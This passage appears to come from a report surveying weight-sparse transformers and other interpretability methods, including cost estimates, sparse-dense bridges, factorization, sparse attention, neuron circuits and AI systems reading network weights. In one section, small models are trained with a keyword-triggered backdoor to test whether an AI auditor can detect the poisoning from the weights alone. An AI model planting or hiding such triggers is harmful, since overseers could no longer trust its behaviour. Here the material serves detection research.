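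A sparse model might not get the full benefit of the newer recipe. Better text should help sparse models too, but having few nonzero weights may make it harder for them to store the varied facts that MMLU tests. OpenAI's sparse models have been trained only on synthetic Python, so they don't show how well sparse models can store such facts.

### Why the multiplier might not stay constant

The estimate assumes that a multiplier measured on very small models also holds for large ones. The T5 law gives some idea of how different the large ones would be. At 99.9% sparsity, it predicts these sizes:

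| | Matching GPT-3's 175 billion weights | Matching the 2024 model's 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 48 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Total parameter count | 48 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| L0 compared with OpenAI's largest (14.8 million) | 3,300 times | 130 times |
| H100s needed to hold the training data for each weight | 9,700 | 380 |
| Channels that a neuron reads, on average | 200 | 70 |

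The row for H100s assumes 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and AdamW's two averages. The last row assumes the same number of layers as the dense model (96 for GPT-3 and 32 for the newer model).

The multiplier may have to grow, because the 200 inputs in the last row are far more than the few dozen that OpenAI describes. Spreading the same 48 billion nonzero weights over ten times as many positions would reduce the average number of inputs only to about 65. It would also raise the cost about tenfold, since the T5 law predicts almost no further improvement in loss.

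Better kernels, fewer dead neurons and reaching the target sparsity sooner would lower the multiplier. Known methods could probably make the model ten times cheaper to run, but making it ten times cheaper to train would require a way to avoid computing most of the gradient.

Even the smaller of the two models needs far more nonzero weights than the tens of millions at which OpenAI had trouble keeping models readable. A company could pay for the run in the table and get a model with GPT-3's ability that is still too complex to understand.

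Interpreting the model could also cost more than training it. The July 2026 study of single weights tried 100 candidate rules for each weight. Doing the same for 1.9 billion weights would take 190 billion rules. At a tenth of a cent per rule, that would cost $190 million, about 12 times the cost of training with a 1,000-fold multiplier. Researchers could sample weights or reuse rules for similar ones, but even with 100 candidates per weight, the study found no robust rule for about 85% of the weights it sampled.

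### A specimen, a narrow tool or a rival

How much these computational demands matter depends on what the model is for. A model built only to be studied has to be trained once and run on perhaps a few billion tokens of test text. It can be slow, and it only needs to be capable enough to contain mechanisms worth studying. The OpenAI researchers want a model with GPT-3's ability for this purpose, and on the estimates above, the computation is feasible if the method keeps working.

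A narrow tool, built for one job in which people need to check how it reaches its answers, would need far less general knowledge and so fewer nonzero weights. But its users would still pay 100 to 1,000 times as much per token as they would for a dense model of equal ability. If the dense model costs 5 cents per million tokens, the sparse one would cost $5 to $50. That might be acceptable for a few important decisions a day, but not for screening all of a company's messages.

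Such a tool would need much less compute if it were less sparse. The models that Sheng and Fu trained to predict steps in logical proofs have about 416 million parameters, and the sparsest has 90% of its weights at zero. By the T5 law, a 90% sparse model needs about 3.6 times as much compute as its dense equivalent. Sheng and Fu's 75% sparse model solved almost all of its compound proofs, so a sparse model can be accurate within a small enough domain. However, the proofs use text of at most 128 tokens, and a neuron in the 90% sparse model still takes input from about 200 of the model's 2,048 channels.

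To rival current models, a sparse model would have to be far more capable than GPT-3. If the multiplier stayed at 100, matching a dense model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations and cost about $70 billion on the assumptions in the table. A developer with that much compute could instead train a much better dense model. Gao and colleagues' doubts that sparse models can reach the highest levels of capability therefore seem well founded unless the multiplier falls close to 1.

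### Sparse experts as a cheaper kind of structure

The weight-sparse mixture of experts that Gao and colleagues proposed would also reduce computation, because only a few experts run for each token. Two 2026 studies examined whether a mixture-of-experts design makes models easier to interpret, though neither used sparse weights.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared neurons inside experts with neurons in dense MLP layers by testing how well a few neurons could identify a concept. The expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew when the model used a smaller share of its experts per token. Whole experts also tended to specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Mixture-of-experts models are already the usual choice for large language models, so any legibility gained this way requires no additional resources.

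*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes the design to improve legibility further. In an ordinary mixture of experts, every active expert can write to every residual channel, so their outputs overlap. In the new design, each of 768 experts reads all 768 channels but writes to only one. The model activates 38 experts per token, so each MLP layer changes at most 38 channels.

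They trained three kinds of model on 10 billion tokens with nearly the same computation per token. They scored readability by having a language model describe what each output channel responds to, then check whether that description fitted new examples from the channel better than another channel's description did.

| Model | Total parameter count | Loss (nats) | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
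| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| One channel per expert | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The new design does better than the dense model on both measures, with far less than a 100-fold increase in computation. The more relevant comparison is with the ordinary mixture of experts, and here too the more readable model predicts less well. The new design gives the correct token a typical probability of 8.9%, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary mixture of experts.

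The ordinary mixture of experts is also less readable than the dense model by this measure. This seems to contradict Herbst and colleagues, but they looked at neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues scored the channels where the experts' outputs add up. The individual experts could be fairly readable even if their combined output is not.

Readable channels made one kind of intervention easier. When a detector that read 15 channels flagged a request as hazardous, the program added a stored pattern to seven channels to steer the model towards refusal. The model then refused 99 of 100 hazardous requests, but also 9 of 100 harmless ones. With the same approach, the dense model refused only two hazardous requests.

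These results don't solve the problem that weight sparsity addresses, because every neuron inside an expert still takes input from all 768 channels, and attention and later layers can mix the separated channels again. A weight-sparse mixture of experts might have few connections and skip most of the computation, but it would still have to store all the zeros unless its training method changed. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described weight-sparse training as needing substantially more compute than dense training.

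## Turning trained dense models into sparse ones

Training a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability, and capable dense models already exist. Some researchers have therefore added sparsity to trained dense models, hoping to keep the models' ability and still get circuits small enough to follow. Their results are also evidence about whether sparsity necessarily reduces capability, or whether much of the loss comes from current ways of training sparse models.

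### A sparse partner for a dense model

Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense model. Before each attention block and each MLP block, an encoder and a decoder, together called a bridge, translate between the two models' residual streams. To predict the sparse model's activations at the same depth, the encoder multiplies the dense model's activations by a matrix and keeps only the largest results. The decoder uses only a matrix to translate back. The sparse model can be much wider than the dense one. In the children's-story pair on Hugging Face, the sparse model has 1,024 channels and the dense model has 128.

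Besides the usual next-token loss, training uses three penalties:

- **Translation error.** The encoder should predict the sparse activations from the dense ones, and the decoder should do the reverse.
- **Dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to some block, the encoder translates, and the sparse model finishes. The penalty is the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the dense model's own.
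- **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model starts, the decoder translates, and the dense model finishes. The penalty is again the divergence from the dense model's own prediction.

The hybrid runs matter because a translation with a small average error can still lose a detail that later blocks need. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks, but a four-layer model has eight blocks and therefore 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues train only on mixtures that switch models exactly once, of which there are 14.

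### Steering the dense model through the sparse one

To test the bridges, the team changed one readable channel in a four-layer sparse model and translated the change into its four-layer dense partner.

The first experiment used the string-closing task. One channel in the sparse model classifies quote type, much like the one in the hand-read circuit. The prompt contained a double-quoted string, and the researchers pushed the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. Suppose the channel is +2 for a double quote and −2 for a single quote, so the change is −4. If the bridge translates one unit of this channel into (0.5, 0, −0.25) on three dense channels, the researchers would add (−2, 0, 1) to those channels at full strength and half as much at half strength. As the strength rose, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote increased steeply.

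The second experiment worked less well. The model should predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. A channel in the sparse model is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The researchers gave the model code ending in `return True` and pushed the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the probability rose less steeply than in the first experiment. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of how the dense model represents the line.

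Both experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer in the same way. The dense model might store the quote type along that direction and use it through a much more tangled mechanism. The team also chose both channels by hand, and two examples give little idea of how often the method would work.

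As evidence that sparse and dense models work alike, Gao and colleagues point out that mostly the same tokens are hard to predict for both. The two models' losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of dense models with different random starting points. However, some tokens are hard for any model to predict, such as an arbitrary name that appears for the first time, so models with different mechanisms could show the same pattern.

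Training a bridged model to cover everything a frontier model does would take too much compute, so the team suggests training one only on text that involves a single important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They think this could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use.

Bridges let people keep using the dense model, so sparsity doesn't reduce the capability available to them. But if the sparse partner predicts less well, the dense model must be doing something that its partner doesn't, and an explanation based on the partner will be incomplete.

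### Splitting each matrix into two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, from August 2026, describes a more direct method. It approximates a trained weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. In this invented example, each row of W is an input and each column an output:

```
            W                       A               B
  2.1   1.0  -0.9   0.1           1   0
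  1.9   0.9  -1.1  -0.1     ≈     1   0    ×    2   1  -1   0
  2.0   1.1  -1.0  -0.1           1   0         0   0   0   3
  0.1  -0.1   0.1   3.0           0   1
```

W has 16 nonzero weights, while A and B together have 8, so the researchers would call this 50% sparse. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit. The first unit adds inputs 1, 2 and 3 and writes the total to outputs 1, 2 and 3. The second passes input 4 to output 4.

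For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first unit has an activation of 2 and the second has an activation of 1. Their outputs are (4, 2, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3), which add up to (4, 2, −2, 3). The original matrix gives (4.1, 1.8, −1.9, 3.0). The factors A and B have only eight nonzero entries in total, but their product AB has ten, so it can keep all ten large entries of W. Zeroing all but eight weights in W would lose two of them.

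The approximation does badly on some inputs. For (1, −1, 0, 0), it gives all zeros, while W gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2). That matters little if the model rarely produces such an input. The method therefore runs the model on a sample of text, collects the inputs h that the matrix receives, and chooses A and B to minimize

the average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

with a cap on the number of nonzero entries. The solver alternates between improving A and improving B. It also works without any text, by fitting W itself. On one GPT-2 matrix at 75% sparsity, this brought AB closer to W (a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415), but the model's predictions were worse.

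To find a circuit, the researchers rank the units by their estimated effect on a task, keep the top ones, and fix the rest at their average activations.

### Replacing every matrix in GPT-2 Small

The most demanding test replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. These have about 85 million weights, and the replacement has 26.77 million, which makes it about 68% sparse. The embeddings and the final output matrix stayed dense.

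The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss after factorization was 3.90 nats. Fine-tuning the nonzero values without changing which entries were zero then lowered the loss to 3.44. For comparison, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's method to train a sparse model from scratch with almost exactly as many nonzero weights, and its loss was 3.45.

The original GPT-2 does better than either, with a loss of roughly 3.29 according to the Hugging Face page for *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, a model trained on the same collection of educational web text. The gap of 0.15 nats is approximate because the held-out passages may differ.

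| Model | Nonzero weights in the 48 matrices | Tokens used | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | 85 million | About 100 billion | About 3.29 |
| Factorized | 26.77 million | 4.2 million, plus GPT-2's own training | 3.90 |
| Factorized and fine-tuned | 26.77 million | 20.6 million, plus GPT-2's own training | 3.44 |
| Sparse from scratch | 26.77 million | 2.884 billion | 3.45 |

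Fine-tuning removed about three-quarters of the loss that factorization had added. Some of that improvement may come from adapting to the text, since GPT-2 was originally trained on a different collection. Mintlify's *reproducing gpt2*, a guide to training such models, reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 on another web collection lowers its loss there from 3.11 to about 2.85. A fair comparison would give the dense model the same fine-tuning, and the loss added by the zeros could then be more than 0.15 nats.

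The factorized model needed 140 times fewer tokens than the sparse model trained from scratch, a large saving for anyone who already has a dense model. But the comparison puts sparse pretraining at a disadvantage, because the researchers evaluated the model trained from scratch 58% of the way through its planned training, when its nonzero count matched the factorized model's. At that point, the learning rate was still about three-quarters of the base rate, and models usually improve as the rate falls.

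A dense model of this size would also have a high loss after so little training. Hugging Face's *mrinaal 124m base* lists a best loss of 3.46 for a 124-million-parameter dense model trained on 2 billion tokens from the same collection. That model's design differs somewhat from GPT-2's, but the similar result suggests that short training accounts for much of the sparse model's loss of 3.45.

The sparse model also has the same width as GPT-2, so it doesn't benefit from widening at a fixed L0. The experiment therefore shows that factorizing a good dense model beats briefly training a sparse one of the same shape, but it doesn't compare factorization with the wide models on OpenAI's frontier.

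### Why two circuits seemed unnecessary

The researchers looked for circuits in both sparse versions of GPT-2 on four tasks. The two versions needed broadly similar numbers of edges to choose a later year and to choose the right pronoun. The model trained from scratch did not need its circuits on the other two tasks, which were the indirect-object task and completing a Python function's documentation with the right argument name. The factorized model's circuits mattered on all four.

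One possible reason is that this model is much less sparse than OpenAI's. The researchers also switched off the activation sparsity that Gao and colleagues use, which may have left more of each computation spread over many neurons. But both conditions applied to all four tasks, so they don't explain why only two failed. The model's size doesn't explain it either, because it was also the same for all four tasks, and the factorized model is no larger.

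A better explanation is that, in the model trained from scratch, the search considered only MLP neurons and not attention channels, whereas the factorized model also has units in its attention matrices. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 identifies indirect objects mostly with attention heads. Completing the documentation similarly requires finding an argument name earlier in the text. If attention mostly does this too, removing a few MLP neurons should have little effect.

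The model's short training may have contributed. The test measures the absolute drop in the model's preference for the right answer, and this drop will be small if the model has barely learned the task. Repeating the search on a fully trained model, with attention channels included, would help separate these explanations.

The ranking method is a further weakness, since it resembles the simple scoring that found much larger circuits than learned pruning in OpenAI's tests.

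### One matrix at a time in larger models

In models larger than GPT-2 Small, the researchers replaced only one MLP matrix, near the middle of each model. The table shows how much the loss changed.

| Model | Loss change at 50% sparsity (nats) | Loss change at 75% sparsity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +0.0009 | +0.0083 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.0012 | +0.0050 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.0007 | +0.0012 |
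| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.0007 | +0.0006 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |

In GPT-2, going from 50% to 75% sparsity multiplied the damage by nine. In the two largest models, it made almost no difference. (The Qwen models got about a million tokens of sample text at 75% sparsity, but only one or two thousand at 50%.)

A small increase in loss from replacing one matrix does not show that a whole large model can be sparsified with little loss. One matrix is a much smaller part of Qwen3.5-27B than of GPT-2, and the rest of the model can absorb the error. The errors also seem to compound. If each of GPT-2's 48 matrices added 0.0083 nats at 75% sparsity, together they would add 0.40. Replacing them all added about 0.6, even at a lower sparsity of 68%. Replacing both matrices in a single MLP layer at 50% sparsity raised the loss by 0.0040 nats, more than four times as much as replacing one.

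The circuits in these single-matrix tests were smaller than those from trained replacements such as transcoders, which substitute a new set of features for an MLP layer's neurons. In the task of choosing a later year, a circuit that kept GPT-2's full preference had 12,303 edges with factorization at 75% sparsity and 184,320 with a transcoder. Each transcoder feature has 3,840 edges and each factorized unit averages 768, so the circuits have 48 features and about 16 units, respectively. The factorized circuit is therefore 15 times smaller because it has roughly a third as many units and a fifth as many edges per unit.

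To check that the sparse factors were responsible, the researchers also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly into dense factors, in two ways. These versions needed more edges than the sparse one, and usually more units. The results were more mixed when they replaced a whole MLP layer, as a transcoder normally does.

### How readable the factors are

A unit with 768 edges is far harder to read than a neuron in OpenAI's sparse models, which has a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI. The circuit of 12,303 edges also covers only one matrix, while OpenAI's sparse circuits average about 500 to 4,000 edges for a whole model, though on simpler tasks.

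The researchers had GPT-5.5 label units that mattered for choosing a later year, based on the passages where each unit was most active. Of the six units they highlight, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. The other two responded to punctuation and species names. But the sample had only 2,048 tokens, and most of the published examples are about lobsters and include many body lengths and dates of discovery. Units might look like number detectors because the sample has so many numbers.

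The factors are not unique either. Different sample text, starting values or sparsity could produce different units for the same matrix, and nothing guarantees that one set reflects the model's concepts better than another. The circuits also describe the approximation, whose outputs can differ from the original model's on particular inputs even when their average losses match.

Factorization has a more basic limit, because it can't give the residual stream the extra width that helped OpenAI's sparse models. If GPT-2 stores several concepts on the same channels, a unit that reads only a few channels still receives a mixture of them.

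The full GPT-2 replacement suggests that removing two-thirds of the weights at the same width reduces capability moderately. This is consistent with the T5 scaling law from Frantar and colleagues, which predicts that 26.77 million nonzero weights at this sparsity are equivalent to about 53 million dense ones, well short of the original 85 million. More fine-tuning might narrow the gap with the original model, since the sparse model was fine-tuned on only 16 million tokens. The experiment doesn't show what would happen at 99% sparsity, where the factors would have fewer than a million nonzero weights.

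### Removing links between tokens

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, removed a different kind of connection. In an ordinary attention head, every token gives at least a little attention to every earlier one, so information can flow between all of them. The researchers added a gate to each of these links. The gate opens with probability

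1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

where q·k is the match between the later token's query and the earlier token's key. A match of 4 opens it 98% of the time, and a match of −4 only 2% of the time. When a gate is closed, nothing passes along that link.

Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimizes

expected open gates + λ × (loss − τ)

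and adjusts λ as it goes. If the loss is above the target, λ rises and prediction gets more weight. If the loss is below it, λ falls and training closes more gates. During one sudden jump in OLMo's loss, the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered. OpenAI's method works the other way round, by fixing L0 and accepting whatever loss results.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
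| Loss of the original model (nats) | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss (nats) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of text | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. In GPT-2, the average head has fewer than ten open links in a 64-token passage. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. Its training cost about $700 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100.

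The reported figures probably understate how much sparsity raises GPT-2's loss, because the model kept training on web text while it was being made sparse. A dense GPT-2 with the same extra training would probably have improved too. This is less of a concern for OLMo, since its extra training used the same collection as its original training, so its increase of about 0.04 nats is a better estimate of the effect of sparsity.

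Short passages could also make links easier to remove. GPT-2's loss here is 3.48, against 3.12 on the same web collection in the figures from Mintlify, presumably because 64 tokens give the model little context. But Draye and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, and gave a dense copy the same training. With about 0.4% of links open, the sparse version found hidden facts in long texts 91.9% of the time, against 91.8% for the dense one, and retrieved hidden passkeys 92.2% of the time, against 92.5%.

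### Smaller circuits in a different model

Draye and colleagues found circuits by ranking attention heads and links by importance and keeping just enough to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the dense one. Across the tasks, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

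Part of the reduction in links follows directly from the training. Training left OLMo with about 230 times fewer open links and GPT-2 with about 450 times fewer, so even the largest reduction in circuit size is smaller than the reduction in the whole model. The drop in the number of heads is more informative because training did not penalize heads directly.

The sparse model's circuits only partly match those of the original dense model. On two GPT-2 tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. Within matched heads, the sparse model's links overlapped with the dense model's strongest ones by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for heads matched at random. The researchers expected this, since they want the model to reorganize into something simpler. But it means the sparse circuits can't be relied on to explain the dense model, which bridges are meant to help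 do.

### Why sparse links are cheaper than sparse weights

Closing 99.8% of the attention links leaves all the weights in place, because a link joins two tokens in one text, while a weight joins two parts of the model and applies to every text. In GPT-2, all 48 attention and MLP matrices stay as dense as before, with two-thirds of their weights in the MLP layers.

For example, an open link from "Mary" to the last token shows that a head moved information from one to the other. It doesn't show which of the 64 numbers in the head's value carried the name, or which features made the head attend to "Mary". Finding that out still requires reading dense matrices. Because the open links change from text to text, this kind of sparsity is closer to activation sparsity than to weight sparsity.

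Much of the attention in a dense model also seems to do little. In the original GPT-2, later heads attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. In the sparse version, this attention falls to about zero in the later layers with almost no effect on loss, because the model barely used those links.

This is good evidence that dense attention is mostly unnecessary, at least up to 7 billion parameters, and that a developer can simplify it without losing much capability, but it is weak evidence about sparse weights. Superposition lets a model use the same weights for many purposes, so a weight that does nothing on one text may matter on another. Deleting the weight affects both texts, whereas a gate can close on the first and open on the second.

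## Whether ordinary dense models can be read without sparse training

Sparse training, sparse partners and factorization all require extra compute or reduce accuracy. They are worth using only if ordinary dense models stay much harder to understand. In 2026, several groups reported that dense models are more readable than most of the field had assumed, and that AI systems can do some of the reading.

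### Small circuits of ordinary neurons

At ICML 2026, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues from Transluce and Stanford University presented *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta with 32 layers and about 459,000 MLP neurons. Many earlier studies of dense models had replaced the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder because researchers believed the neurons themselves were too hard to interpret.

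The main task is to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each neuron, the team computes

estimated effect = (activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × gradient

The gradient is how quickly the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3 on the first phrase and 1 on the second, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.4. The researchers average this estimate over 300 pairs of phrases, keep the highest-scoring neurons, fix the rest at their average activations, and test the result on 40 new pairs.

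Circuits were about 100 times smaller when built from the neurons' activations instead of the values that the MLP layer writes to the residual stream. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages the model to line up concepts with neurons. Nothing comparable ties a concept to one residual channel. RelP, a better way of computing the gradient, also helped. It treats attention patterns, normalization divisors and the neurons' gates as fixed, and takes one backward pass through the model instead of the older method's ten.

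With both changes, about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them almost eliminated that preference. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller, so the learned features had no advantage over plain neurons on this task.

These 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the attention layers keep running normally. In "The secretaries near the cars have", attention presumably carries the subject's grammatical number past "cars" to the verb. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but that attention will need a method that splits up the weights.

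The connections were much denser than one would expect from the neuron count. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to recover 80% of the preference. If all 1,000 neurons stayed in the circuit, each would take input from 100 others on average. This count can't be compared directly with the 500 to 4,000 edges that OpenAI's sparse circuits average, because an edge in those circuits is a single weight. An edge in Llama is an estimate of how much one neuron influences another on one particular input, summed over 4,096 residual channels and any attention heads in between, so each one leaves much more to explain.

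The team also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, then sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. These results are good evidence that some neurons in a dense model have a clear function. But the six groups leave out nine-tenths of the neurons that the search found, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

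### One main job per neuron

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a much broader claim in an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on October 15, 2026. Cammarata co-wrote some of the work that popularized the idea of polysemantic neurons, but now thinks the field misread the evidence. In extracts quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata argues that a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings usually develop from one another. For example, one neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of what researchers had attributed to superposition.

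The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A revision of the essay on October 30 made the claim more modest. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revised essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

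The essay's figures come from different tests:

| | 2023 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | A random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit |
| Standard | A description predicts the activations | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

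In the 2023 project, which Cammarata worked on at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron and then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. A neuron passed if the predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with its real activations. Under the new standard, a neuron passes if the things it responds to have a common theme. The "iy" neuron could pass the new test but fail the old one, because the description "fires on the letters iy" poorly predicts its activation on "do it yourself".

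GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Repeating the 2023 test with a current language model as the reader would show how much of the rise is due to the tools. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the rise.

The Qwen figure also uses a different unit, the pole, which is apparently one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in recent models can respond to one thing by going positive and to another by going negative. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in 81% of neurons. The audit classified another 7% of poles as having two related jobs and 2 to 4% as not yet understood.

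### Replies to the essay

Reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a major moment in scientific history to calling it fine. thezvi takes a position between these and stresses that nobody measured a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. It also quotes a post that lists Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, among the less excited researchers.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters in practice because switching off a "V shape" neuron to stop a model from recognizing cars will also affect how it recognizes cats,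 even if the grouping is natural.

Nanda's other objection, that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, would hold even if every label were right. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Checking neurons one at a time reveals little about such combinations, and Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, which makes 1.3 trillion possible pairs. If 2 to 4% of the poles remain unexplained, something could also go unnoticed in roughly 65,000 to 130,000 places.

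Cammarata argues that each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean, as in a crossword, so mapping a whole network might be easier than explaining only the part that handles deception. This is plausible, but so far it is a prediction. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper with the full audit had not yet appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay.

### AI systems that read weights

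A strong enough AI might be able to read a network that no person can follow. On November 2, 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read, write and repair the weights of other networks. In their most striking result, Astra changed 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small dense language model, and raised that model's score on the MATH-500 test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

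Besides looking at the numbers, Astra could run Python and study the small model's answers to practice problems, according to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). It found a direction in two layers that was linked to the model repeating itself. Before the edit, 93% of answers ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens, often without reaching a result. Afterwards, 33.1% ran to the limit. The same approach brought no meaningful improvement when the MIT team tried it on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, because that model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause. A fault in a dense model can evidently be easy to locate even if the model's skills are not.

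Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra named the right game 12 times out of 12 when given only the weights of four small game-playing networks, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Most of the information was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the board, and a person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap. On a network newly trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them and did not identify which action whacks them.

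Astra's audits of language models were similarly shallow. Goworek and colleagues trained small models to write gibberish after a secret keyword, then asked Astra to pick the poisoned model out of a pair using only the weights. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the poisoned data was mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when that data came at the end, which could be luck. It never found the keyword or described what the poisoned model does.

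A test with a language model as the reader suggests that some correct answers come from recognizing the dataset. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. Claude correctly worked out that the ten outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos, form two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the groups but misnamed every class pair it interpreted, because it relied on the dataset's usual order. Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle, where most of a circuit would be.

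Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested several models on 42 tasks and found that the best could read small networks but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. The networks that Astra repaired are also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. But models from late 2025 could barely read weights at all in the Turing Institute's tests, so these limits may not last long.

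### A sparse network that AI could read completely

The most complete reading in the Turing Institute's study was of a sparse network. Astra wrote a network to play the video game Breakout, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights (about 4%) nonzero. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn the network back into ordinary Python code without running it. Each model took a few minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

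Sparsity may not be the only reason Astra's network could be turned into code, because Astra also planned the network as a program before writing any weights. Its decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000, which make them switch fully on or off. Opus 5.5 wrote a network that is almost as sparse, with about 6% of weights nonzero, but its units switch less sharply, and the code recovered from it matches the network only on board states that can occur in a real game. A network trained in the usual way for the same game has almost no zeros, and the study reports no attempt to turn one into code. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much sparsity helped.

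The written networks also face a trade-off between legibility and capability. Breakout has a simple winning strategy that fits in a short program, but there is no such strategy for recognizing handwritten digits. On that task, Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for a trained network of the same shape.

Editing a dense model's weights may be a more practical way to combine capability with legibility. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), AI systems taught weaker dense models new tasks this way. The sparsest successful edits changed a few thousand weights and were about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers could tell from the weights what these edits had added, but the rest of the model stayed as hard to read as before.

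### Named neurons and exact connections

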